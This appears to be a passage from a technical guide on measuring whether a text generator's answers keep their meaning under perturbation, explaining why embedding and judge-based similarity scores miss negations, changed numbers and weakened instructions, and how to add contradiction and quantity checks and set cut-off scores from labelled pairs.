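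Over a whole test set of such triplets, eight recent encoders ranked the paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best reached 84%. Cao also used a harder test, SemAntoNeg, in which the correct paraphrase may negate an opposite word, such as "not closed" for "open". With three candidates, the recent encoders averaged 59% and two older ones averaged 33%, the same as guessing. A 7-billion-parameter encoder built on the language model Qwen2 reached 82%, but two other encoders built on language models scored only 59% and 55%, so building an encoder on a large language model doesn't guarantee a high score.

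Since a few entries of the embedding carry most of the information about negation, Cao gave those entries more weight. Let *t*, *p* and *n* be the embeddings of a text, its paraphrase and its negation. Entry *k* contributes

*v*ₖ = *t*ₖ*p*ₖ / (‖t‖ ‖p‖) − *t*ₖ*n*ₖ / (‖t‖ ‖n‖)

to the gap between the two cosines. Cao averaged *v*ₖ over the training examples, scaled the averages by dividing them by the largest one, and multiplied each entry by a weight

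*w*ₖ = exp(*a* · *v̄*ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(*a* · *v̄*ᵢ),

where *v̄*ₖ is the scaled average and a larger *a* puts more emphasis on negation. With 200 training examples from SemAntoNeg, the mean for the eight encoders rose from 59% to 74%, and the large Qwen2 encoder went from 82% to 87%. This is cheap and leaves the encoder itself unchanged, but the best result still means a wrong choice in about one case in eight.

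Frias audited a program already in use that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test, which scored between 0.83 and 0.9997. For example, "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug", in otherwise identical sentences, scored 0.9608. The program didn't raise an alarm for any of the 15 faithful rewrites either.

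The scores were even worse at detecting changed quantities and weakened instructions than negation. On two sets of texts, the AUROC (the probability that a faithful rewrite scores higher than a changed one) was 0.43 and 0.44 for negation, slightly worse than chance. It was 0.16 and 0.07 for changed quantities, and 0.00 and 0.13 for instructions weakened from "must" to "should", which means the weakened instructions nearly always scored higher than faithful rewrites.

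Frias then tested nine encoder set-ups on pairs matched for word overlap, so that reversals and rewordings shared about as many words with the original. At high overlap, the two best set-ups reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90, so good encoders can distinguish reversals from rewordings when word overlap is matched. When Frias compared closely worded reversals with freely worded agreements, as people would naturally write them, the AUROC was 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons. Output pairs from a text generator resemble the natural case more than the matched one. However, the matched set had only 80 pairs, one person labelled them, and all the texts were short instructions, so the size of the effect could differ for chatbot answers.

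### NLI models and language models as scorers

An NLI model reads both texts together, so it ought to handle negation better, though there is less direct evidence on this. When Frias replaced the cosine with an NLI model, the AUROC was 0.83 on the first set of texts and 0.53 on the second, which came from a separate writing session. The second set had only 40 pairs, and the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the NLI model may be useless there or moderately good.

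Frias also cites Hossain and colleagues (2020), who found so little negation in NLI data that a model could ignore it and still score well. This seems to conflict with the risk, raised earlier for MNLI, that a model learns to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, but the two problems could occur in different models. A tester can check for both with two pairs. The model should report a contradiction between "accepted" and "not accepted", but not between "accepted" and "not refused".

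Language models used as judges clearly react to an added "not". In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven of them to rate the similarity of two texts from 0 to 100. The second text had one sentence altered by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. All seven gave negation the lowest average scores. When the texts were a single sentence and its negation, the averages ranged from 18 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4 to 52 for OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model's higher score is not necessarily a mistake, because the instructions gave credit for a shared topic. Aksoy and colleagues point out that they always negated sentences by inserting "not", so a judge could have reacted to the word without understanding the sentence.

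There are reasons to keep testing whether scores miss negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews earlier results, including a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traces one cause inside the models. When a prompt contains a negation, the parts of the network that supported the original answer attend to it less, while other answers gain support. If this correction is too weak, the model still gives the original answer. These works concern models that answer questions, and negation may be easier to handle for a judge that compares two finished texts.

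### Why 4% looks closer to 40% than to 3.56%

The earlier example, in which sentences reporting a 2% and a 20% revenue increase had a BERTScore of 0.97, comes from a larger study by Huang and colleagues. They collected 9,227 sentences with numbers from company filings, financial news and social media. They changed one number at a time, either by a random amount or by one of seven rules, such as moving a date by some years or turning 1,000 into 10,000. They then checked whether BERTScore was lower the further the new number was from the original.

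| Test | Random changes | Rule-based changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest number scores above the farthest | 92.14% | 83.09% |
| Rank correlation over all variants of a sentence | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Smaller change scores above a larger one in a different sentence | 67.27% | 48.15% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first and last rows. These results are for the standard BERT model. A version trained further on financial text scored about the same, with 48.60% on the hardest test, so the extra training did not help.

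Huang and colleagues use three sentences to explain the problem: "Revenue increased by 3.56%", "Revenue increased by 4%" and "Revenue increased by 40%". The 4% sentence scores 0.9639 against the 3.56% sentence and 0.9764 against the 40% sentence, although 4 is far closer to 3.56 than to 40. One cause is that the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56". The network therefore gets no single representation of the value, and the two extra tokens have no natural counterpart in the 4% sentence.

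The other cause is greedy matching, which pairs each token with the most similar one available. "4" is paired with "40" because their embeddings are similar. Huang and colleagues attribute this similarity to the shared digit, but a network such as BERT receives each token as a vocabulary entry, not a string of characters. The embeddings are more likely similar because "4" and "40" occur in the same kinds of sentence, between "by" and "%". If so, "4" and "70" would match nearly as well.

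Their results cover only two models, both from the BERT family, and only the order of the scores, which does not supply a cut-off. A model could rank the nearest and farthest numbers correctly nine times out of ten and still score both above 0.95, in which case any practical cut-off would accept both.

Part of the "right" order is doubtful too. Two of the rules change the unit, turning "1 week" into "7 days" or "110 million" into "0.11 billion". The paper defines distance using the bare number, so "15%" and "15M" both count as 15, and it doesn't describe converting units first. Without conversion, "7 days" would be 6 away from "1 week", and "1 month" would be 0 away. Some of BERTScore's failures under the rule-based changes could then be due to errors in the "right" order. This problem can't explain the example with 4% and 40%, or the weak results with random changes.

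### Sentence encoders and numbers

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 sentence encoders, including recent ones built on large language models. They took financial questions from an existing dataset and had a language model write versions with the comparison reversed, such as "below" for "above". For each of the resulting 1,000 questions, the model then wrote two answers that differ only in the number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an answer with a 20% stake should be closer to the question than one with a 5% stake. On average, the encoders placed the right answer closer 54% of the time. Encoders built on language models reached 56% and older ones 51%.

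Accuracy varied with the format of the number. It averaged 62% for decimals such as 0.8, about 52% for two-digit whole numbers (as in a change from 30 days to 90) and 50% for four-digit ones. The best single result was 74%.

This test is harder than a robustness test in one respect. An encoder has to represent 20 as greater than 15 and 5 as less, whereas scoring output pairs only requires distinguishing 30 from 90, so an encoder could fail the first task and pass the second. But the cosine would also have to fall more for a different number than for a harmless rewording, and the example of 2% and 20% suggests that, for BERTScore at least, it doesn't fall far.

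### Same value, different wording

Variant F shows the opposite error. "Four weeks and two days" is exactly 30 days, but it replaces one word of the baseline with four. Suppose that identical words match with a similarity of 1 and that "30" and "90" match at 0.95. Suppose also that the new words in F match words in the baseline at 0.87 on average, and that "30" in the baseline matches its closest word in F at 0.90. These values are invented but plausible. Leaving out punctuation, BERTScore's F1 is then 0.99 for C, which has the wrong deadline, and 0.97 for F, which has the right one, so any cut-off that accepts F also accepts C.

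Similarity scores can also be too low when the same quantity is written in different ways, such as "one week" and "7 days", "8%" and "0.08", or "half" and "50%". Deng and colleagues report that encoders handle 8% and 0.08 differently, though they measured accuracy with each format, not the similarity between the two. In a robustness test, such pairs cause false alarms. A text generator that sometimes writes "two weeks" and sometimes "14 days" would look unreliable. The test would also overrate a generator that always writes "days" but occasionally gets the number wrong.

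### Swapped roles, "or" for "and", and weaker wording

Changes in word order cause similar trouble. "The courier refunds the shop" and "The shop refunds the courier" contain the same words, and only the order shows who pays. Leung and colleagues conclude that BERT-based scores often miss the effect of word order, which fits BERTScore's weak result on the swapped-word pairs in PAWS. BERT does have some information about roles. In Ettinger's test, "served" was a more probable ending for "which customer the waitress had" than for the reversed phrase, and the larger model got 86% of such comparisons right, but only 43% when the probabilities had to differ by at least 0.01.

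Swapping "and" with "or" can change a rule just as much. A shop that requires "a receipt and the original packaging" for returns turns away customers who have only one of them, though they would qualify if the rule said "or". All seven judges in the study by Aksoy and colleagues penalized this kind of change the least. On a rating scale whose top level means completely equivalent, Gemma placed 75% of the "and"/"or" pairs at that level. Many such swaps in Wikipedia articles may be nearly harmless, so 75% isn't the judge's error rate, but someone testing a returns assistant should include a few swaps that do matter.

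Embeddings contain information about quantifiers and hedges that cosine similarity can miss. Karwa and Singh's classifier separated "two cookies" from "several cookies" with 95% accuracy, and "The car is red" from "The car could be red" with 98%. Yet the program Frias audited handled the change from "must" to "should" worst. These findings are compatible because a trained classifier can easily detect a difference that has little effect on an untrained average over all the embedding's entries.

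Dates and severity are often expressed as numbers. Deng and colleagues mention blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110. The sentences look almost the same, but the second patient may be in danger. They left dates out of their test because comparing dates is more complicated. Huang and colleagues included changes such as "Sep. 28, 2025" to "Sep. 28, 2029" but give no separate result for them. Testers whose systems quote appointment or filing dates have little published evidence to rely on.

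### One wrong sentence in a long answer

All of these errors are even harder to detect from the scores in longer passages. Aksoy and colleagues took Wikipedia passages of 1 to 19 sentences, altered one sentence in each, and had the seven judges score each result against the original. Every judge's average score rose with length. A score equal to the percentage of unaltered sentences would be 100 · (*k* − 1)/*k* for a passage of *k* sentences, or 90 for ten sentences. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and two of the three GPT-5.6 models averaged more than this formula gives at every length.

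The judges differed widely on the same kind of error. When one sentence was negated in passages of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or more, while GPT-4o scored 16% that high. A tester who accepted every pair scoring 90 or more would miss nearly all of these negations with GPT-5.6 Sol and catch most of them with GPT-4o. GPT-4o isn't necessarily the better scorer, since its scores varied much more and Aksoy and colleagues did not test how it rates paraphrases of the same length that preserve the meaning.

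The score also depended on where the error was and what surrounded it. GPT-4o and Gemma deducted up to 5 or 6 points more when the altered sentence came in the first half. Surrounding the altered sentence with text on another subject raised the average score in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and error. A wrong return deadline may therefore lower the score less in an answer that also covers delivery and gift cards than in one only about returns.

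Gemma's average score for negated passages rose from 81 to 91 when the instructions left out the descriptions of the score levels, and fell to 64 when they used a scale based on equivalence. Asking whether two answers state the same facts would probably suit a robustness test better than asking how similar they are, but even the stricter scale did not remove the effect of length.

### Checking for contradictions

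A tester can add checks for errors that a similarity score tends to miss. The simplest check for negation is the loosest form of the two-way NLI test, which fails a pair only on a contradiction. This should catch pair B, where "No" is paired with "Yes". Pair F should pass if the model can work out that four weeks and two days are 30 days; otherwise, the test may wrongly fail it.

C is less certain to fail, because it contradicts the baseline only if the model treats "within 30 days" as ruling out later returns, as most readers do. If the tester instead requires entailment in both directions, C fails under either reading, but harmless omissions such as E also fail.

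Comparing negation words takes even less computation. Hospital software has long used such rules. For example, NegEx, which Chapman and colleagues published in 2001, finds negated symptoms in discharge summaries. A rule like this would detect "No" and "cannot" in B. It would miss the difference between "withhold" and "administer", which contain no negation word, and would wrongly flag a difference between "not refused" and "accepted".

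### Extracting and comparing quantities

Numbers call for arithmetic, which an ordinary program does reliably once it has the values. Huang and colleagues recommend combining embeddings with an explicit comparison of numbers, though they do not build such a scorer. A simple version finds every quantity in both answers, converts it to a standard unit, and accepts a match if

|*q*_b − *q*_v| ≤ *τ*,

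where *q*_b and *q*_v are the converted quantities from the baseline and variant answers and *τ* is the tolerance. For the deadline in the returns case, *q*_b is 30 days. C gives 90, a difference of 60 days, and fails. F gives 4 × 7 + 2 = 30 and passes even with a tolerance of zero.

How much two numbers can differ and still count as equivalent depends on what the number is for. A legal deadline allows no difference. An answer that rounds 1.98 million visitors to "about 2 million" needs a tolerance of at least 1%. "A month" is harder because it can mean anything from 28 to 31 days. A tolerance of three days around 30 would cover that range, but it would also accept an answer of 33 days.

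B contains no quantity. If the program compares only the quantities that appear in both answers, B passes. If it treats a missing quantity as a failure, B fails, but so does E, and the program can't distinguish a denial from a short "yes". It needs to be used together with the contradiction check.

A list of quantities also omits what each one measures and whether it is a minimum or a maximum. "Return it within 30 days and we refund you within 14" contains the same two periods as "Return it within 14 days and we refund you within 30", and "at least 30 days" has the same number and unit as "at most 30 days". To tell these apart, the program has to store the missing information with each value, for instance "return period, at most, 30 days". Extracting it requires a language model or carefully written rules, and either can make mistakes.

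### Comparing claim by claim

The third check is the claim-by-claim comparison already described for long answers. The baseline in the returns case claims that opened items can be returned and that the limit is 30 days. B fails the first claim, while C passes it and should fail the second. Each claim is scored separately, so the correct sentences in a long answer cannot raise the score of a failed claim.

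Splitting a text into claims does not help with arithmetic, however. The model that compares the claims still has to detect that "30 days" differs from "90 days" and equals "four weeks and two days". It also has to handle negation, which is why *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* uses a language model as well as embedding-based scores to compare claims.

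Extraction can add errors. Aksoy and colleagues had Gemma turn each text into triples of subject, relation and object, and scored the overlap between the two sets. Identical texts should score 100, but they averaged 58 because the model extracted different triples each time. In one case, it called the same ship "the half-built sloop" on one pass and "Stork" on the other. An altered text outscored an identical one of the same length in 37% to 41% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if alterations had no effect. Extracting claims from only one answer and checking them against the full text of the other removes the need for two extractions to agree. Running the whole procedure on identical texts is an easy way to measure the remaining noise.

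| Check | B ("No") | C (90 days) | F (four weeks and two days) | Still misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Caught | Depends on how literally the model reads | Passes if the model can convert the period | Omissions and refusals |
| Quantities | Caught only if a missing quantity counts as a failure | Caught | Passes | Swapped roles, hedges, numbers attached to the wrong thing |
| Claim by claim | Caught | Caught if the comparison handles numbers | Passes if the comparison handles units | Claims lost or distorted in extraction |

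Rewriting every period in days before running the other checks can help. F becomes "Yes, opened items can be returned within 30 days", the same as the baseline, so the NLI model no longer has to do the conversion. The quantity check then catches C and the contradiction check catches B. A pair should pass only if it passes every check, but this rule increases false alarms. Three independent checks that each reject 5% of equivalent pairs would together reject about 14%.

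A combination like this could perform worse on new texts than it did in development. Frias tried to repair the cosine by taking word overlap into account, and balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on changed and faithful texts, was 0.75 on the first set of texts but 0.53 on a set from a separate writing session. A tester should therefore try the checks on planted errors written by someone else, and record how many errors of each type the checks detect. The set needs pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, and pairs that mean the same thing but share hardly any words. Frias found no pairs with the same wording and opposite meanings in the test suites of four widely used software components that rely on such scores.

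## Choosing the cut-off score

A robustness test needs a rule that turns each score into a verdict. It uses two thresholds, which people often confuse. The cut-off is the score an output pair must reach to pass. The failure limit is the largest share of non-equivalent pairs at which the tester still calls the system robust. So "a threshold of 0.9" could mean that a pair has to score at least 0.9, or that 90% of the pairs have to pass.

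LatticeFlow's *Text Robustness*, an evaluation from a company that sells software for testing AI, has thresholds for both individual pairs of answers and the overall score. A language model compares each variant answer with the baseline answer and grades the pair 1, 0.5 or 0, where 0.5 means a partial match with meaningful differences. On the overall score, which also runs from 0 to 1, LatticeFlow calls a system "moderately robust" at 0.7 and "highly robust" at 0.9, without giving reasons. It defines this score as the share of equivalent pairs, but doesn't explain how to count a pair graded 0.5. If every pair were a partial match, the system would score 0 if the tester counted only full matches and 0.5 if the tester averaged the grades.

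The cut-off score determines which pairs count as failures, so the tester has to set it before the failure limit. The choice depends on the scorer and on the definition of "same meaning". The failure limit depends on how many failures users can tolerate, and a tester might take it from a contract or a standard.

### How much the pass rate depends on the cut-off

*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* shows how much a small difference in scores can change a pass rate. Four open language models answered 11,515 Reddit questions, and the researchers scored each answer against a reference. One of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the references by summarising people's replies. The study did not perturb the questions, so its pass rates do not measure robustness.

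| Score | Lowest model average | Highest model average |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 99.10% | 99.51% |
| BERTScore F1 | 83.29% | 84.83% |
| MoverScore | 50.92% | 53.42% |

MoverScore is based on the least total movement needed to turn one text's token embeddings into the other's. All three scores are for the same answers, so the gap between 99% and 51% comes from their different scales.

At a cut-off of 85% on BERTScore, 46.2% of Mistral-7B's answers pass, compared with 16.4% of Gemma2-9B's, although the two averages are only 1.54 points apart. The pass rates differ this much because the scores are tightly packed, with standard deviations of 1.61 and 1.77 points, and many of them lie close to 85%. If each model's scores followed a bell curve with the reported average and spread, the pass rates would be roughly as follows.

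| Cut-off on BERTScore | Mistral-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Over 99% | 97% |
| 83% | 87% | 57% |
| 85% | 46% | 17% |
| 87% | 9% | 2% |

Moving the cut-off by two points takes Mistral-7B from 87% to 46%, and the scores alone give no reason to prefer either figure.

A cut-off very close to 100% is no safer. For the question "What's the strangest unsolved mystery?", the reference mentioned the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass and the Bermuda Triangle, among others. Gemma2-9B named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which the reference did not mention, yet its answer had a cosine similarity of 99.52%. That answer would pass even a cut-off of 99.5%, which only 11.0% of Gemma2-9B's answers exceed. A score of 99% is ordinary on this scale, since three of the four models never scored below 97.8% on any question, but the paper treats averages above 99% as evidence that the models preserved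 the meaning.

### Setting a cut-off from labelled pairs

To find out which scores go with a change of meaning, the tester needs people's judgments on a sample of pairs.

1. Collect output pairs from the text generator under test, using the perturbations planned for the real test.
2. Have people label each pair "same" or "changed" without seeing its score. They need a written list of the points that the answers have to get right.
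3. Score every pair.
4. For each possible cut-off *t*, calculate the detection rate, which is the share of changed pairs that score below *t*, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unchanged pairs that score below *t*.
5. Choose a cut-off according to the cost of each error, and measure both rates again on labelled pairs that played no part in the choice.

Raising the cut-off flags more pairs, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate each rise or stay the same. Plotting the first rate against the second across all cut-offs gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC used in earlier comparisons of scorers.

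Suppose 50 of 1,000 output pairs changed in meaning. At a cut-off of 0.80, the scorer detects 80% of the changed pairs and falsely flags 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning changed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Meaning unchanged | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%. Unchanged pairs outnumber changed ones 19 to 1, so even a 10% false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. Unless the tester corrects for the scorer's errors, the measured failure rate will be 13.5% instead of 5%.

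Other cut-offs on the same scorer might give these results.

| Cut-off | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Changes found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 94% | 30% | 47 | 285 | 14% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.80 finds ten more changes but adds 76 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed change is more than 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising it again to 0.90 finds seven more changes but adds 190 false alarms, so a missed change would have to be more than 27 times as bad. If the shop spends five minutes reading each false alarm and an hour dealing with complaints about each missed wrong deadline, a missed change is 12 times as bad, and 0.80 is the best of the three cut-offs. For instructions about medicines, a missed change could easily be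 hundreds of times as bad as a false alarm.

The share of flags that are right also depends on how many pairs changed. If 500 of the 1,000 pairs had changed, the same scorer at 0.80 would raise 450 flags, and 400 of them, or 89%, would be right. Flags will therefore look much more trustworthy on a calibration set that is half planted errors than in a real test.

Fifty changed pairs are also a small sample. If a scorer detects 40 of the 50, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 67% to 89%. Planting errors quickly provides more examples, but errors a text generator makes itself may score differently.

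Sometimes no cut-off works. For the program that missed all 56 changes of meaning, Frias searched for a better cut-off on the test pairs themselves, which should inflate the result. No cut-off gave a balanced accuracy above 0.58, and guessing gives 0.5. A tester who gets a result like that needs a different scorer.

### Where published cut-offs come from

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 tests on three language models. Metamorphic testing checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as expected. For instance, a paraphrased question should get the same answer as the original. Where outputs should agree in meaning, Cho and colleagues counted them as equivalent if a small sentence encoder scored their similarity above 0.8.

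The researchers began with a cut-off of 0.6, inspired by an earlier framework that compared outputs differently. After examining preliminary output pairs by hand, they raised it to 0.8, which kept 75% of the "true positives". The passage doesn't define that term. If a true positive is an equivalent pair that the scorer rightly accepts, the cut-off falsely flags a quarter of the equivalent pairs. If it is a real fault that the scorer rightly reports, the cut-off misses a quarter of the faults. The first reading fits better, because raising the cut-off makes the scorer accept fewer pairs and flag more.

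Cho and colleagues also checked 937 reported violations by hand. About 60% seem to have been genuine, although the paper calls this figure both a true-positive and a false-positive rate in the same sentence. Some of the false alarms came from perturbations that changed the meaning of the input. No choice of cut-off can fix these, because the cut-off applies only to the outputs. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article about the same tests, acknowledges that the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle", the software-testing term for whatever decides whether an output is right.

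*SPARTA* (2025) tests the robustness of systems that find the part of an image described in a text. It filters the perturbed inputs, keeping a paraphrase only if its cosine similarity to the original text is above 0.825. The researchers tried several cut-offs on labelled pairs and chose this one for its higher precision. That precision was still only 0.671, so about a third of the accepted pairs were not paraphrases according to the labels.

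Precision here is the share of accepted pairs that match, and recall is the share of matching pairs that the scorer accepts. (BERTScore uses the same two terms for matching tokens.) Many researchers choose the cut-off with the highest F1, which combines the two. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) reports a cut-off of 0.89 chosen this way, with an F1 of 0.72. Two texts that shared the phrase "covert influence" but made different predictions scored 0.875, only 0.015 below the cut-off.

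F1 is a poor guide for choosing a cut-off when most pairs are equivalent. In the 1,000-pair case, accepting every pair gives a precision of 0.95, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.97. The cut-off of 0.80 has a lower F1, 0.94, even though it finds 40 of the 50 changes and accepting every pair finds none.

Researchers can give precision and recall different weights when choosing a cut-off. *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026) had people judge whether pairs of Hebrew questions were equivalent, tried every cut-off from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01, and chose 0.78 using a measure that favours precision. Precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.70. The high precision suited the paper's purpose of giving a language-analysis system credit only for questions that clearly matched. In a robustness test, a recall of 0.70 means false alarms on 30% of unchanged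 pairs, or 285 out of 950.

Other cut-offs follow convention. *AegisShield* (2025), which compares machine-written descriptions of security threats with experts' descriptions, adopts 0.7 because thresholds in the literature typically lie between 0.5 and 0.7. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) checked one common encoder against human ratings of sentence pairs. Pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.6 and 0.7 had a median human rating of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. That rating means the sentences are "roughly equivalent" but differ in important information, so a robustness test should fail such pairs.

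Ready-made software also has default cut-offs. Frias found a default of 0.8 in a LlamaIndex tool that checks whether an answer is correct, and 0.95 in a LangChain tool that removes duplicate documents. He tested five cut-offs that are in use, from 0.30 to 0.95, with nine encoder set-ups on two tasks. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

The choice of cut-off score can reverse the conclusion of a robustness test. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, studied TextFooler, a program that swaps words for supposed synonyms until a text classifier changes its label. It turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues raised the required similarity to match human judgments of meaning and added a grammar check, the program's success rate fell from over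 80% to under 20%. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) tightened the similarity requirements on four such programs, and the success rate of one dropped close to zero. These cut-offs apply to inputs, but a cut-off on outputs affects the number of failures just as directly.

### Why a cut-off does not carry over

A cut-off that works for one scorer can be useless for another. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) applied six encoders to the same 1,379 sentence pairs. People had rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, and their rank correlations with the human ratings were between 0.81 and 0.86, but a cut-off of 0.8 gave different results for each. The table shows the results for three of them. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that people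 had rated at 0.8 or more.

| Encoder | Pairs accepted at 0.8 | Precision | Precision after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

For the calibration, Tacheny took 5,749 other rated pairs and fitted a function for each encoder that converts the cosine *s* into an estimate of the human rating:

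g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*s + *b*))).

Fitting sets *a* and *b* so that the estimates are as close as possible to the ratings. Like the rescaling of BERTScore, this makes the scores easier to read but leaves the pairs in the same order. The curve also has a ceiling. None of the calibrated test scores reached 0.9, so every pair would have failed a cut-off of 0.9.

The calibrated scores closely matched ratings from the same benchmark, with an average gap of at most 0.04. On two datasets with different sentences and rating instructions, the gap was between 0.06 and 0.14, and the calibrated scores were too low. Tacheny thinks the instructions are the most likely cause, because those raters judged how related two sentences were rather than how similar they were. A tester should therefore calibrate on labels for the relation being tested. Even then, this kind of calibration estimates the average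 rating people would give, not the probability that two answers are equivalent.

The best cut-off also changes with the subject matter. *ASSESS* (2025) compares mathematical statements in a formal language, and its best cut-off was 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.38 on another, where the same meaning could take more varied forms. Wording has a similar effect. When Frias separated closely worded pairs from freely worded ones, the best cut-offs for the two groups differed by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and task. An update that makes a text generator chattier could therefore raise its measured failure rate without changing what it tells customers.

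Frank and Afli found that three language models used as judges agreed less with human ratings on longer texts. The average rank correlation was above 0.80 for texts of fewer than ten words and 0.64 for texts of 20 words or more. A cut-off chosen on one-line answers may therefore fail on paragraphs, particularly because a single wrong sentence lowers the score less in a longer text.

There is less evidence on whether a cut-off for one language works for another. The average BERTScore of unrelated text had to be calculated separately for each language, which suggests that raw scores are not comparable across languages. The Hebrew cut-off of 0.78 came from a multilingual encoder, but such an encoder doesn't necessarily put French or Hindi pairs on the same scale.

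### Separate cut-offs and an undecided band

Setting a separate cut-off for each task and language accounts for these differences, but it takes a lot of labelling. If 5% of pairs change in meaning, a tester has to label about 1,000 pairs to find 50 changed ones, so four tasks in three languages would need about 12,000 labels. Cut-offs can be even more specific in semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Tacheny cites a method by Schroeder and colleagues that learns a separate cut-off for every stored answer.

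*ASSESS* recommends reporting results over a range of cut-offs, which takes little extra work and shows whether a conclusion depends on one arbitrary value. If system X has fewer failures than system Y at every reasonable cut-off, the comparison is fairly safe. The range still needs sensible limits. *SINdex* (2025), which groups answers by meaning to detect false statements, found that a cut-off above 0.95 put equivalent answers with different wording into separate groups, and its results got worse.

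The tester can also use two cut-offs and have people read the pairs that score between them. In the 1,000-pair case, the tester could fail every pair below 0.70, pass every pair at 0.90 or above, and send the rest for review.

| Score | Changed | Unchanged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 30 | 19 | Fail |
| From 0.70 to below 0.90 | 17 | 266 | A person decides |
| 0.90 or above | 3 | 665 | Pass |

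If the reviewers make no mistakes, the test finds 47 of the 50 changes with 19 false alarms, while the single cut-off of 0.80 found 40 with 95 false alarms. The test requires 283 readings, which would take about nine and a half hours at two minutes each. Another 49 readings would remove the false alarms below 0.70.

A paper can use two cut-offs for different tests rather than as a band of this kind. Cho and colleagues use both 0.8 and 0.4, but 0.4 applies to tests in which the outputs should differ, for instance after the program has replaced a word with its opposite.

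The band helps only if the scorer's mistakes fall inside it. Embedding scorers often give very high scores to pairs with reversed instructions or wrong numbers, so no one would read these errors. A tester should therefore also have people read a random sample of the pairs above the band. If 3 of the 668 pairs there differ in meaning, a sample of 100 will probably contain none of them, but it would reveal the problem if one pair in twenty differed.

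### Guarantees from a limited number of labels

A detection rate measured on 50 pairs is only an estimate. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can set a cut-off with a guarantee that holds for small samples, whatever the distribution of scores.

Arrange the scores of *n* changed pairs from lowest to highest, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. To catch a new changed pair with a probability of at least 1 − α, the tester sets the cut-off just above *s*ₖ, where

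k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the new pair comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined order. It therefore falls at or below *s*ₖ with a probability of at least *k*/(*n* + 1).

With 50 changed pairs and a target of 90%, *k* is 46, so the cut-off goes just above the fifth-highest score. With a target of 99%, *k* would be 51, but there are only 50 scores, so the tester would need at least 99 changed pairs.

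The guarantee requires the labelled pairs and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Planted errors are not exchangeable with natural ones. A new version of the text generator, another type of perturbation or a different group of users can also break the assumption. The guaranteed probability is an average over all the sets of labelled pairs that the tester might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a lower detection rate.

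To check a cut-off, a tester can choose it first and then try it on fresh changed pairs. If it catches all 59 out of 59, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such pairs, because a cut-off that missed 5% would catch all 59 with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048.

Neither method limits false alarms, and a poor scorer can reach any detection rate by flagging nearly everything. In Frias's audit, the changed instructions scored up to 0.9997 and the faithful rewrites no higher than 0.993. A cut-off high enough to catch every change would also have flagged every faithful rewrite.

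### When the labellers disagree

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. In the study by Bulian and colleagues described earlier, two ratings of the same short answer agreed 92% of the time. Two labellers would agree about that often if each independently mislabelled 4% of the pairs.

When few pairs have changed, a 4% labelling error rate makes a good scorer's detection rate look much too low. Among the 1,000 pairs, a labeller would correctly mark 48 of the 50 changed pairs, but would also mark 38 of the 950 unchanged ones as changed. A perfect scorer would flag only 48 of these 86 pairs, so its detection rate would appear to be 56%. A tester who trusted the labels would raise the cut-off to catch the other 38, and would get more false alarms.

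Taking the majority vote of three labellers cuts random slips from 4% to about 0.5%, but it doesn't settle disagreements about what counts as the same meaning. If two of the three think "with a receipt" is a minor detail, their opinion becomes the standard for the whole test.

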